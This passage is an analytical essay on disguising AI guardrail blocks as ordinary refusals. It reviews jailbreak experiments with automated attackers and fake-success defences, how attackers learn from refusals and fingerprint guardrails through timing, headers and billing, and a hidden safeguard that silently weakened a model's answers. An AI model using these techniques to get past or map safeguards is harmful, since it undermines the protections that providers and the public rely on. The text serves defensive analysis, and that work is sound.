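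Misdirection adds false successes. The defence catches a share 1 − *b*<sub>D</sub> of the attempts and answers them with harmless text, and the judge accepts a share *g* of those answers. Each attempt therefore produces an accepted fake with probability *g*(1 − *b*<sub>D</sub>) and an accepted real success with probability *b*<sub>D</sub>(1 − *b*<sub>A</sub>), as before. However many attempts the attacker makes, the mixture stays the same. The chance that *K* checks turn up at least one real success is then at most

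1 − (1 + *b*<sub>D</sub>(1 − *b*<sub>A</sub>) / (*g*(1 − *b*<sub>D</sub>)))<sup>−*K*</sup>.

Suppose the defence misses 1 per cent of harmful replies, and the judge misses 5 per cent of real successes and mistakes 70 per cent of misdirecting replies for successes. The judge's figures are within the ranges Soosahabi and Namsani estimated for six judge models, which missed 1 to 21 per cent of plainly harmful replies and accepted 43 to 98 per cent of misdirecting ones.

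| Defence | Attacker's limit | Chance of a verified success |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 100 attempts | about 0.62 |
| Blocking | 500 attempts | about 0.99 |
| Misdirection | any number of attempts, 1 check | at most 0.014 |
| Misdirection | any number of attempts, 10 checks | at most 0.13 |

Misdirection produces this large difference without reducing the number of harmful replies that get through. In 100 attempts the judge accepts about 70 replies on average, of which 69 are fakes and one is real. An attacker who checks all of them has the same 62 per cent chance of success as under blocking. The defence has turned an automatic search into one that needs about 70 manual checks, so its value depends on how long each check takes. The model excludes cases where success is easily verified, such as whether a program runs. In those cases *K* is in effect as large as *N*, and the limit disappears.

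The bound also covers only a single round, so an attacker who makes one check in each of 50 independent rounds could have up to a 49 per cent chance of success overall. But fakes that the judge accepts in one round may mislead the attacker in the next. The model leaves out this effect, which Soosahabi and Namsani expect would strengthen the defence.

An attacker can respond with a stricter judge. Soosahabi and Namsani combined their six judges and raised the standard for accepting a reply. The share of fakes accepted fell from 71 to 8 per cent, while the share of real successes overlooked rose from 3 to 18 per cent. By their own formula, this change helps the attacker considerably, although they describe it as a trade-off that limits the attacker. With a defence that misses 1 per cent and five checks per round, the bound rises from about 0.07 to 0.39. Misdirection still beats blocking over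 a long search, as it did in their attack runs, but the very low figures in the table depend on a judge that is easy to fool.

### Persistence and learning

Soosahabi and Namsani argue that predictable refusals give an automated search useful feedback, which helps the attacker's chance of success approach certainty. Their blocking formula implies that the chance approaches certainty, but not that refusals give useful feedback. It is the formula given earlier for a non-adaptive attacker, with *b*<sub>D</sub>(1 − *b*<sub>A</sub>) in place of *p*. It shows that repeated attempts make success more likely against a filter that sometimes misses, and that easily recognised refusals save the attacker from checking failures by hand.

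A more general version of their argument doesn't assume that attempts are independent. It assumes only that, until the judge first accepts a reply, each new attempt has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of producing an accepted one. The chance of finding nothing then shrinks towards zero as attempts accumulate. This version also covers adaptive attackers, but it assumes the fixed chance instead of deriving it from what they learn. It also doesn't ensure that attackers succeed quickly. If the fixed chance is 1 in 1,000, they need about 4,600 attempts to be guaranteed a 99 per cent chance of success, and a provider may have closed the account by then.

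This model assumes that the judge recognises every refusal. A uniform refusal satisfies that assumption, so it doesn't improve the defender's position. The formula is the same for an explained refusal, a uniform one and a dropped connection, because it doesn't include the message sent with a block. The quantities in the formula deserve more attention. With the figures above, limiting the attacker to 20 attempts instead of 100 cuts the chance of success from 62 to 17 per cent, and halving the defence's miss rate while still allowing 100 attempts cuts it to 38 per cent.

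A model of what silent denial is supposed to prevent must let the success rate rise as the attacker learns. Suppose, purely for illustration, that explained refusals let an attacker raise the rate by 5 per cent of its current value with each attempt, starting from the same 0.95 per cent. After 50 attempts the chance of at least one success would be about 87 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for an attacker who learned nothing. Uniform refusals would bring the chance down to 38 per cent if they stopped all of that learning, but would make no difference if the attacker learned just as fast from the bare fact of failure. Finding the real figure for learning takes an experiment in which otherwise identical attackers receive different refusals.

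## Experiments that change what the attacker is told

The most direct test of silent denial would give some attackers explained refusals and others uniform ones, and keep everything else the same, including the model, the guardrail, the harmful goals and the number of attempts. In the uniform group, guardrail blocks, model refusals and errors would all produce the same reply after the same delay. Assessors who didn't know which group a reply came from would count the goals for which attackers had obtained something harmful.

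A third group could send attempts prepared in advance and see no replies until the end. Any advantage the uniform group had over this group would show how much attackers gain from knowing that an attempt failed, and any advantage the explained group had over the uniform group would show how much more they gain from knowing why.

The trial would have to be fairly large. If attackers reached 20 per cent of their goals with explained refusals and 10 per cent with uniform ones, each group would need about 200 goals to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.

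None of the experiments below makes this comparison. Researchers have replaced refusals with fake successes, given attackers either numerical scores or bare decisions, and compared the wording of refusals across models. The results provide some evidence about how attackers use feedback, but little about explained refusals.

### Fake successes in place of refusals

Soosahabi and Namsani tested misdirection by running automated attacks against defended models. They gave each of 50 goals from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, to three attack programs: PAIR, GPTFuzz and AutoDAN-Turbo. Each program stops once its judge scores an attempt as successful. PAIR and GPTFuzz could make up to 50 attempts per goal, and AutoDAN-Turbo could run for up to 20 rounds.

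The targets were Vicuna-13B, an older open model with some safety training, and a version of Llama 3 with its tendency to refuse suppressed. Llama Guard 3, a guardrail from Meta, checked every reply. In the blocking runs, a refusal replaced any reply that Llama Guard classed as harmful. In the misdirection runs, the replacement was a friendly opening, a harmless passage built from the scrambled words of the request, and a follow-up question.

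After setting aside the fakes, Soosahabi and Namsani had two more models check every success the attack programs claimed, and settled disagreements by hand. They counted a success as verified only if the reply contained harmful content that someone could act on.

| Attacker and target | Verified successes in 50 goals: blocking | Verified successes in 50 goals: misdirection | Average length of a run: blocking | Average length of a run: misdirection |
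|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz, Vicuna | 10 | 0 | 37.5 attempts | 6.8 attempts |
| GPTFuzz, modified Llama 3 | 10 | 1 | 34.0 attempts | 6.4 attempts |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 5 | 0 | 45.4 attempts | 20.4 attempts |
| PAIR, modified Llama 3 | 5 | 0 | 41.4 attempts | 15.8 attempts |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna | 3 | 0 | 18.8 rounds | 19.2 rounds |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, modified Llama 3 | 8 | 0 | 16.3 rounds | 13.0 rounds |

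Over all six pairings, verified successes fell from 41 in 300 runs to 1. Some individual results are weak. For example, AutoDAN-Turbo's drop from three successes to none on Vicuna could easily be chance. But successes fell in every pairing, and GPTFuzz's drop from 20 per cent to 0 and 2 per cent is too large to dismiss.

Most of the misdirected GPTFuzz and PAIR runs ended early because the program stopped when the judge mistook a fake for a success. GPTFuzz reported 96 successes in 100 misdirected runs. Of these, 86 were fakes from the defence, nine were other replies that contained nothing harmful or usable, and one was real. PAIR reported 90 successes, all of them fakes.

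An attack that stops after seven attempts has fewer chances to succeed than one that runs for 37, whatever feedback it gets. Under blocking, GPTFuzz and PAIR achieved 30 verified successes in about 7,900 attempts. Under misdirection, they made only about 2,500 attempts and achieved one verified success. If each program had kept the success rate per attempt that it had against each target under blocking, those 2,500 attempts would have produced roughly eight successes.

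Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the attacker stopping early. The rest may come from misleading feedback, which sent the search in the wrong direction, or from later attempts being better than earlier ones. A uniform refusal can't produce the main effect, because it gives the attacker no reason to stop.

AutoDAN-Turbo's runs on Vicuna are the exception. They didn't end early, and 45 of the 50 used up their rounds without a claimed success, compared with 44 under blocking. Soosahabi and Namsani consider this consistent with fakes degrading the scores the program uses to choose its next strategy. Such an effect on learning would be more relevant to silent denial, but the evidence for it is the difference between three successes and none.

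An attacker who knows about the defence can prepare for it, so Soosahabi and Namsani tested a version of PAIR whose judge was given a warning about replies that look cooperative but are useless. This version also confirmed each apparent success before stopping. Against Vicuna, it reached 2 of the 50 goals under misdirection and 5 under blocking. Even with the warning, 35 of the 37 successes it reported under misdirection were fakes.

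With so few real successes, the difference between 4 and 10 per cent could be chance. The attacker was also not very persistent. It stopped at the first success it had confirmed, after 26 attempts on average. A person who found the reply useless could have restarted the search with about half the attempts left.

Misdirection also has risks. When Soosahabi and Namsani instructed the modified Llama 3 to write misleading but safe replies, some of the replies were harmful, while the fakes built from scrambled words stayed harmless.

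They acknowledge that they didn't study how misdirection affects harmless users, and that chatbots may still need clear refusals as warnings or explanations. Misdirection acts on the same false positives as blocking, so a user whose harmless question triggers the guardrail would get a friendly, meaningless answer and an invitation to continue. The experiments also cover only requests for harmful text, not agents with tools.

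### ProAct

*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* tests a similar defence, ProAct, on a wider range of models and attackers. The model's own refusal triggers ProAct, although a guardrail can trigger it too. A second model then sees a short summary of the request's topic and writes a reply that looks like a harmful answer. Many of these replies are meaningless strings of symbols presented as encoded instructions. A third model judges the fake reply and sends it back for revision until it passes as harmful or the budget runs out.

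The experiments covered six target models, including GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, with four attackers and four sets of harmful goals. The table averages the published success rates over all the models and sets of goals.

| Attacker | Average success rate without ProAct | Average success rate with ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34% | 1% |
| TAP | 42% | 4% |
| DAGR | 78% | 21% |
| X-Teaming | 85% | 42% |

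ProAct worked best against the weaker attackers. X-Teaming, which attacks through whole conversations instead of single requests, still succeeded on 80 per cent of one set of goals against Qwen2.5-32B, down from 95 per cent without ProAct. On that set, 29 to 95 per cent of ProAct's successful defences came from fooling the attacker's judge into stopping, depending on the attacker and the target.

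The gains from adding ProAct to an existing output filter varied by attack. On GPT-4.1-mini, the filter alone cut X-Teaming's success rate from 77–98 per cent to 8–26 per cent, and adding ProAct cut it to 2 per cent or less. DAGR still succeeded 30–41 per cent of the time against the combination, compared with 44–49 per cent against the filter alone.

These figures call for some caution because the paper takes its success rates from the attack programs' own reports, and a program that has accepted a fake would normally report a success. The paper doesn't explain how it kept the fakes out of the count. Soosahabi and Namsani's smaller experiment is more convincing on this point because they checked the claimed successes separately.

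ProAct also did not include a test against an attacker who knew about the defence. The closest test used stronger judges, and in it GPT-5 gave 100 of the fakes an average of 4.52 out of 5 for compliance with the harmful request. But GPT-5 was not told that the replies might be fakes. An attacker who had read the paper could tell the judge to reject any reply that claims to hide its instructions in code.

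The claim that ProAct doesn't affect usefulness rests on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions on things like format and length. Scores were identical with and without ProAct, as one would expect, because ProAct acts only after a refusal and models have little reason to refuse these tasks. IFEval doesn't measure what happens when a model wrongly refuses a harmless question. With ProAct, the person who asked it may get a reply claiming to contain instructions for a crime.

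Among PAIR attacks that eventually got past an input filter, 12 per cent succeeded on the first step, 36 per cent by the third, 80 per cent by the fourth and all of them by the fifth. The paper concludes that PAIR used the early refusals to improve its later attempts.

The figures don't establish that attackers learned from the refusals. They leave out the attacks that failed, so the total was bound to reach 100 per cent, and it would have risen with repeated attempts even without learning. The jump at the fourth step looks more like learning than luck, but the researchers would have needed a second group of attackers, who made the same number of attempts without seeing the refusals, to measure the effect.

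### Numerical scores and bare decisions

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only the feedback. They compared several systems that decide whether a request is safe, including Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and GPT-6 Astra, which they prompted to act as a judge.

For each of the two, they selected the 50 blocked requests closest to the blocking threshold. An automated search then tried to get each request through in at most eight queries. In one version the search received the judge's probabilities, and in the other it received only the resulting action (pass the request, block it, send it for review or direct the user to support).

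Against Jev, the search succeeded on 5 of the 50 requests with the probabilities and on 4 with only the action. Against GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded on 11 with the probabilities and 14 without them. Both differences could be due to chance. Successful searches against Jev did seem to need fewer queries with the probabilities, a median of four compared with six without, although these medians come from only five and four searches.

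This fits the pattern Kaneko and Baldwin found. If attackers reach the same goals with or without the extra information, withholding it only delays them.

The result doesn't show that feedback is unimportant, because the search could make only eight queries and chose from a pool of nine phrases, which left it little room to learn. Even the poorer feedback also gave the attacker more information than a uniform refusal would. An attacker who sees "block" change to "review" can tell that the last edit helped, while a uniform refusal would give the same reply in both cases.

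Some of the successes may not have involved learning. When Li and colleagues repeated identical requests without any attack, GPT-6 Astra changed its action 7.5 per cent of the time and Jev 1 per cent of the time. A request near the threshold might therefore get past GPT-6 Astra because the search made several attempts. A success meant only that the judge passed the request. The experiment didn't test whether a chatbot would then have given a harmful answer.

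### Uniform wording and refusal rates

An older study appears to support uniform refusals directly. In *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) sent 510 harmful or unsuitable prompts to nine models and examined how the replies began. The three most common refusal phrases opened 93 per cent of Claude 3 Opus's replies, the highest share of any model. Claude 3 Opus also had the highest refusal rate, at 94.5 per cent. The researchers concluded that a uniform set of refusals can significantly improve security.

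The correlation is also weak, at about 0.22 across the nine models when calculated from the published figures, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Without Claude 3 it becomes slightly negative, at −0.18. GPT-3.5 had the second-highest refusal rate, yet only 72 per cent of its replies opened with one of its three most common phrases.

Even a strong correlation across nine models wouldn't show causation, because the models differ in size, training data and the effort their makers put into safety. A company that trains its model thoroughly may get both more refusals and more regular ones. The measure of uniformity also rises automatically with the number of refusals, because Li and colleagues divided the count of common refusal phrases by all 510 replies, and a model that refuses more often has more chances to use those phrases.

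"Security" in this study means the share of single prompts that a model refused. Nobody tried again after a refusal, so the wording could not help or hinder an attacker. The study also covered only the models' own refusals, not guardrail blocks or errors.

Li and colleagues also tested for a causal effect by training three open models to begin their refusals with a chosen phrase. They tried three phrases on each model, each time training it on 50 of its own safe replies, edited to fit the phrase. Refusal rates rose by between 1 and 5.5 percentage points in eight of the nine cases. But training a model on 50 examples of refusing might make it refuse more often whatever the phrase. The study had no comparison group trained on the same replies with their original wording, which would have separated the two effects.

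### What failed attempts cost

So far an attempt has counted the same whether the guardrail blocked it or not. In practice, a blocked attempt may bring the attacker closer to losing the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that research on attacks should take this into account. Their work concerns image classifiers, such as those that keep indecent pictures off social media. They express the cost of an attack as

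cost = *Q*<sub>total</sub> × *c*<sub>0</sub> + *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> × *c*<sub>flagged</sub>

where *Q*<sub>total</sub> is the number of attempts, *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> is the number that the classifier flags as bad, *c*<sub>0</sub> is the small cost of any attempt and *c*<sub>flagged</sub> is the additional cost of a flagged one. The additional cost comes from measures such as slowing the account down, suspending it or blocking its network address. An attacker can get round these by buying more accounts, but that costs money.

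Debenedetti and colleagues examined existing attacks that use only the classifier's decision, and found that at least half of the attempts were flagged. The most efficient attack needed a median of 328 attempts, of which 244 were flagged. If a platform suspended an account after 20 flagged images, this attack would use up 13 accounts. If each attempt cost the attacker one cent and each flag a further dollar, the total would be about $247, of which $244 would come from flags.

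Attackers can adapt to this too. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned the attacks to replace flagged attempts with unflagged ones. For the most economical attack, this cut flagged attempts by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but increased unflagged ones by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. At the prices above, the cost would fall to about $120 or less. Another attack needed at least 350 times as many unflagged attempts to reduce flagged ones by less than half, which saves money only if a flagged attempt costs about a thousand times as much as an unflagged one.

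It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models, because small changes to an image are easier to control than changes to the meaning of a sentence. But automated attacks on language models also make many attempts for each success. In Soosahabi and Namsani's blocking runs, GPTFuzz made 170 to 190 attempts per verified success, and PAIR made more than 400. A provider that suspended accounts after 50 suspicious requests would force either program to use several accounts per success, whatever information its refusals gave.

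Counting each account's requests isn't enough if an attacker can spread the work over many accounts. Defenders can instead look for patterns across requests, such as dozens of variants of one harmful question from apparently unconnected users. Together, these variants are hard to explain innocently, even though each may look only mildly suspicious.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, reported that a single bit of feedback per request, flagged or not flagged, was enough to defeat classifiers protecting deployed models. It recommends adding monitoring over batches of requests, because developing such attacks sets off many flags. McKenzie and colleagues advise making all rejections look alike to counter staged attacks, which overcome safeguards one at a time.

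These two recommendations address different weaknesses, and a provider can follow both. Monitoring and limits on attempts look like the better choice if one must come first, because a uniform refusal still gives the attacker the bit that defeated those classifiers. A limit on attempts restricts how many such bits the attacker can collect.

Silent denial may make monitoring more effective by hiding which attempts were flagged. The redesigned attacks on image classifiers depend on that information. If guardrail blocks and model refusals look the same, an attacker can't tell which failures count towards a suspension and may have to treat every refusal as a risk. This seems plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

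Limits and monitoring fail against an attacker who searches elsewhere. Soosahabi and Namsani point out that someone can find a working request offline or against another model and then replay it on the real target. If it works the first time, there is no series of attempts to detect and no refusal to learn from, so only a filter that recognises the request can still protect the target.

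## Whether blocked requests can be made to look like unanswered ones

Silent denial can lead an attacker to target the wrong layer only if a guardrail block looks like a model refusal, an error or a timeout. Giving them all the same wording isn't enough. Designers of encryption protocols have tried since the late 1990s to make different failures look identical, and researchers have kept finding differences that the designers had overlooked or thought too small to matter.

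### Error messages in encryption protocols

In older versions of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, a browser could open a connection by choosing a secret number, putting it into a standard format and encrypting it with the server's public key. The server then decrypted the message and checked the format.

Bleichenbacher (1998) showed that a server can reveal an encrypted number just by reporting whether messages are correctly formatted. An eavesdropper who has recorded the encrypted number sends the server altered versions of it and notes which ones pass the format check. Each pass narrows the range in which the original number can lie. According to *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (Böck, Somorovsky and Young, 2018), Bleichenbacher expected the attack to take about a million messages. An improved version needs about 10,000 against the most revealing servers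 and 18 million against the least revealing. Less informative replies can therefore multiply the number of messages needed by 1,800 without stopping the attack.

Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) describes a similar leak in the encryption of ordinary traffic. TLS often encrypted text in fixed-size blocks (CBC mode) and filled up the last block with padding. An attacker who could tell bad padding from other errors could use the receiver as an oracle to recover the text. ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) traces the problem to TLS adding its authentication code, a tag that exposes tampering, before encryption instead of after. The receiver therefore had to decrypt a forged message and look at its padding before it could reject the message.

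The designers kept both methods and tried to hide the cause of each failure. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.2* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2008) requires servers to handle a badly formatted secret in a manner "indistinguishable" from a correct one. The server substitutes a random number and continues without sending an error, so the connection fails later, as it would if the format had been right and the number wrong. For bad padding, the receiver must send the same error as for a bad authentication code. It must also take essentially the same time in both cases, which it can do by computing the code even when the padding is wrong. Administrators may log the real cause, provided the log doesn't leak it.

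Dierks and Rescorla acknowledged that a small difference in timing remained, but didn't believe that anyone could exploit it.

### The differences that survived

In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson exploited a timing difference of a few hundred processor cycles, roughly a tenth of a microsecond, in an attack on TLS they named Lucky Thirteen. In its simplest form, the attack needed about 8 million connections and an attacker on the same local network, and the researchers didn't consider it a significant danger to ordinary users. But an earlier mathematical proof that the affected part of TLS was secure relied on the assumption that attackers couldn't tell why decryption failed. That assumption was false for software that followed the standard's advice.

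Fixing one leak could also open another. According to a correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, the first TLS defence against Bleichenbacher's attack removed the telltale error message but introduced a potentially exploitable difference in timing. In *Revisiting SSL/TLS Implementations* (2014), Meyer, Somorovsky and colleagues found further leaks of this kind, although every version of the standard had told developers to make the cases indistinguishable.

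Böck and colleagues then scanned live websites and found the old weakness on almost a third of the 100 most popular domains, including Facebook's, although earlier tests had found most open-source TLS software secure. They used the weakness to sign a message with Facebook's private key. Many of the servers revealed the kind of failure through something other than the content of the error message. Some reset the connection for one kind of failure and let it time out for another, and some sent the same error twice.

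A developer of s2n, Amazon's TLS library, responded to these findings in *A closer look at ROBOT, BB Attacks, timing attacks in general*. When a connection fails in a suspicious way, s2n closes it without sending an error. The developer admitted that this violates the standard but thought frustrating attackers was more important.

The lasting remedy was to remove the vulnerable designs. AlFardan and Paterson recommended replacing CBC mode with authenticated encryption, in which decryption returns either the text or a single error, with no separate padding check whose result could leak. Böck and colleagues recommended abandoning the old way of sending the secret number. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, supports neither CBC mode nor that way of sending the number.

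Under the new design, the sender of a forged message still sees it fail. This does no harm, because the sender expected the failure and learns nothing about the secret from it. Guardrails can't get the same protection by hiding why a request went unanswered, because some harmful requests will get answers, and each answer gives the attacker a wording that works.

### What has to match in an AI service

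The servers that Böck and colleagues identified had matched one property but not others. An AI service has to match at least eight properties, most of which also affect honest customers.

| Property | How a guardrail block can stand out | What matching it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Status code | A block returns an error code and a model refusal returns "success" | If everything returns "success", customers' programs can't detect faults; if blocks pass for faults, programs resend them |
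| Headers | A content-filter label appears, or a header from the model's server is missing | Developers lose labels they use to trace problems, and every server involved must send the same set |
| Wording | The same sentence appears every time | The provider must replace the model's own refusals too, or have a model write a new one for each block |
| Length | Every block is equally long, while model refusals vary | Nothing extra if a model writes the refusal; otherwise the provider needs stock replies of many lengths |
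| Response time | Input blocks arrive early and output blocks late | Refusals take longer |
| Point where streaming stops | An answer breaks off partway | Every user waits for the complete answer |
| Tokens billed | The bill shows no output for a request the model never received | The provider charges for text nobody wrote, or absorbs the cost of real refusals |
| Later action against the account | Only blocks count towards a suspension | The provider acts later, or also counts failures that were harmless |

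Wording looks like the easiest feature to match, but to give every refusal the same stock sentence, the provider must first recognise the model's refusals. The guardrail's blocks are easy to identify, but the model's refusals can take any form, which is why *0%, 45%, or 99%* used a second model to judge them. Such a judge will sometimes be wrong, and a reply that answers half a question and declines the rest is not clearly a refusal or an answer. Replacing a good refusal also removes anything useful in it, such as a safe alternative or the number of a crisis line.

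Streaming creates a different problem, because chatbots usually display an answer as the model writes it. If an output filter stops a 12-second answer after four seconds, the attacker has a third of the answer and knows that the request got past the input filter and the model's training. The provider can prevent this by withholding all text until the filter has finished. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) calculates the wait as the sum of the times for the prompt filter, the model, the response filter and the network, because each step has to finish before the next starts. In this example, every honest user would wait more than 12 seconds to see any text, even though only a few users are attackers.

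Anthropic doesn't disguise blocked requests from developers who use the Claude API. According to its page *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier interrupts a stream, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal", a category and an explanation. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic also told developers to remove or rewrite the refused turn, because otherwise the refusals would continue. If conversations continue normally after the model itself refuses, an attacker could use those repeated refusals to identify a block even without the label.

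Billing can also reveal that a request was blocked. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output only if it falls into one of three categories, including biology. It does so to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it chose categories in which it measures few false positives. This makes failed attempts more expensive for attackers and spares most users who trigger a filter by mistake. But if Anthropic removed the category labels and kept the billing rule, an attacker could still tell from the charges whether a refusal fell into one of those three categories.

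### Delaying a block

If an input filter blocks a request in 50 milliseconds, while the model takes 1.5 seconds on average to write a refusal, an attacker can tell the two apart by timing the responses.

These numbers are illustrative, but real gaps can be larger. *Persona Guardrail* reports that 90 per cent of its checks finished in under 100 milliseconds. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports 255 to 400 milliseconds for guardrails that are themselves language models. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested a guardrail on security logs. The system responded to blocked inputs in about half a second and to inputs that passed in 10 to 15 seconds. A blocked input needed one call to a language model, and an input that passed needed three in sequence.

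The obvious fix is to delay each refusal by another 1.45 seconds. This takes hardly any computing power. A service that blocks 100 requests a second would have about 145 more connections open at any moment. However, a user whose harmless question is blocked would also wait 1.5 seconds for a refusal that was ready almost at once.

A fixed delay can give blocked requests the same average response time as refusals, but not the same variation. If the model's refusal times follow a bell curve with an average of 1.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, and delayed blocks always arrive within 10 milliseconds of 1.5 seconds, a real refusal lands in that window about 2.7 per cent of the time. One reply in the window is weak evidence of a block, but three real refusals in a row would land there only about once in 50,000 tries. Network noise makes this difference harder to detect but doesn't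 remove it. If the noise added a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, block times would still vary only a sixth as much as refusal times.

Random delays aren't automatically better. AlFardan and Paterson rejected them for TLS because an attacker can average them out over many measurements. If the provider adds a random delay of 0 to 2 seconds to each block, blocks take 1.05 seconds on average, while refusals still take 1.5. An attacker could tell those averages apart with reasonable confidence from about 20 replies of each kind.

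The provider has to draw the delay from the same distribution as real refusal times. If the averages still differed by 50 milliseconds, with the same spread, the attacker would need about 650 replies of each kind to detect the difference. Refusal times depend on the length of the request, the load on the servers and the version of the model, so the provider has to keep measuring them and adjusting the delays.

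Another method is to release every refusal at a common deadline. With a 2.4-second deadline, only about 1 model refusal in 740 would be late. This would delay blocks by 2.35 seconds and model refusals by 0.9 seconds on average. *Mirage* (2026) applies a similar idea to a different leak, in which a fast reply reveals that the system has recently processed the same text. Its defence delays fast replies to near the top of the normal range of slow ones. In its tests, this prevented the leak across a range of settings, and more padding added a small, predictable delay.

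For refusals, a deadline conflicts with streaming. The service can't detect a refusal until the model has written some of the reply, so it has to hold back the beginning of every reply, including answers.

Output filters make the problem worse because their blocks arrive late. If the model spends 12 seconds on an answer that the filter then withholds, the provider can't send the refusal earlier. To hide the difference, it would have to delay all other refusals until about 12 seconds had passed. A provider might reasonably hide input blocks among model refusals and leave output blocks recognisable.

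### How well outsiders can identify a block

Hackett and Garraghan measured how well the ordinary ways of disguising a block work. They tested 162 configurations, combining nine guardrails, six ways of returning a block and three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They sent each one 40 requests and, seeing only what any customer would see, detected the guardrail in every configuration.

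They also tested whether they could tell guardrail blocks from the models' own refusals on 100 new prompts, and reached an average F1 score of 98 per cent. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of replies labelled as blocks that really were blocks, and recall is the share of real blocks that received the label. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For example, if 50 of 100 refusals come from the guardrail, someone who labels 50 refusals as blocks and gets 49 right has a precision, recall and F1 of 98 per cent. For five of the nine guardrails, blocks were perfectly separated from other refusals.

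In Hackett and Garraghan's results, status codes, headers and wording were the most reliable signals. Timing helped but also produced false positives, because a model without a guardrail sometimes gives a malicious prompt a shorter reply, which arrives sooner. An attacker who relies on timing alone may therefore conclude that a guardrail is present when there is none.

A simpler method that checked only status codes, headers and response structure found 67 per cent of the guardrails, as one would expect if four of the six ways of blocking changed at least one of these and two didn't. The full method also caught the blocks that looked normal on these checks, so returning a "success" code with a polite sentence does little to hide a block. A language model that read only the text of the replies found 86 per cent of the guardrails, but also reported one in 33 per cent of the systems that had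 none.

The full method raised no false alarms on the unprotected systems. The simpler judge's false alarm rate was exactly one in three, which suggests that there may have been very few unprotected systems, perhaps only the three models on their own. If so, the absence of false alarms is much weaker evidence than the 162 detections.

The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. Hackett and Garraghan did the work for Lancaster University and Mindgard, which sells AI security testing and whose product includes a tool that detects guardrails before further testing. An independent replication would be useful, though this interest isn't a reason to dismiss the numbers. The published figures measure only how well blocks are recognised. Mindgard argues that recognising blocks makes automated attacks more effective, which fits the arithmetic for two filters in a row, but it doesn't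 report attack success rates with and without this knowledge.

The study's 162 detections are good evidence that the usual ways of blocking requests are easy to recognise, but little evidence about a carefully disguised block. Each of the six ways of blocking that the researchers tested left a recognisable pattern. Mindgard's article on the study mentions error codes, explicit explanations, special headers and a generic apology sent with a "success" code, all of which occur in practice. It doesn't list the six methods tested or describe one that imitated the model's refusals in wording, length and timing together.

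In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) went further and identified which guardrail was in use, with perfect accuracy in several scenarios involving four open-source guardrails.

### A better disguise

The TLS rule of carrying on with a random number suggests a better way to disguise blocked requests. When the guardrail blocks a request, the service could replace it with an instruction to decline and pass that to the usual model. The model would then write the refusal, so its wording, length, speed and token count would come from the same process as those of an ordinary refusal. This would take one short model call for each block, which the provider would otherwise avoid.

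Replacing a blocked prompt with an instruction to refuse would still not imitate an ordinary refusal perfectly. Models often mention the subject of a request when they decline it, so the instruction would have to include the subject without passing on the manipulation the guardrail caught. Longer requests also take longer to process, so replacing a long prompt with a short instruction could produce a faster refusal.

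Building the detector into the model would remove some of these differences. *Safety Beyond the Interface* reports that small classifiers that read a model's internal states can detect harmful content with high accuracy, without a separate guardrail on another server. The model would process every request in full, so a block would no longer arrive suspiciously early. But if the detector acted only after the model had begun to answer, the stream would still break off partway, unlike a refusal.

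## Anthropic's hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 and what providers disclose

In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a safeguard that relied on silent degradation. The next day, after researchers protested, it announced that it would withdraw the safeguard. The episode has little direct relevance to uniform refusals, but it led Anthropic to explain publicly why a provider might want a safeguard that users can't see.

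### The safeguard on page 13

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which had extra classifiers, went to the public. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer any request the classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). It promised to tell users whenever this happened, so all three safeguards were visible.

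The announcement didn't mention a fourth safeguard. Anthropic described that one on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, the document in which it reports safety tests. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Instead, it would make Fable 5 itself less effective, and it named three possible methods:

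- prompt modification, which changes the text that the model receives
- steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains a small part of the model or adds a small trained part to it

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30 per cent of their traffic. Companies that train large models probably send far more than the average, which would make the share smaller.

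thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also quotes a later part of the passage, where Anthropic wrote that Claude would still respond helpfully and that, apart from being less useful for this work, the model was expected to behave much as before.

Weakening a model without leaving traces seems to have taken some work. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic treated these as a possible sign of distress in the model and found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched. Those measurements concerned the model's welfare and didn't test whether users could tell a weakened answer from a normal one.

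### The objections and the reversal

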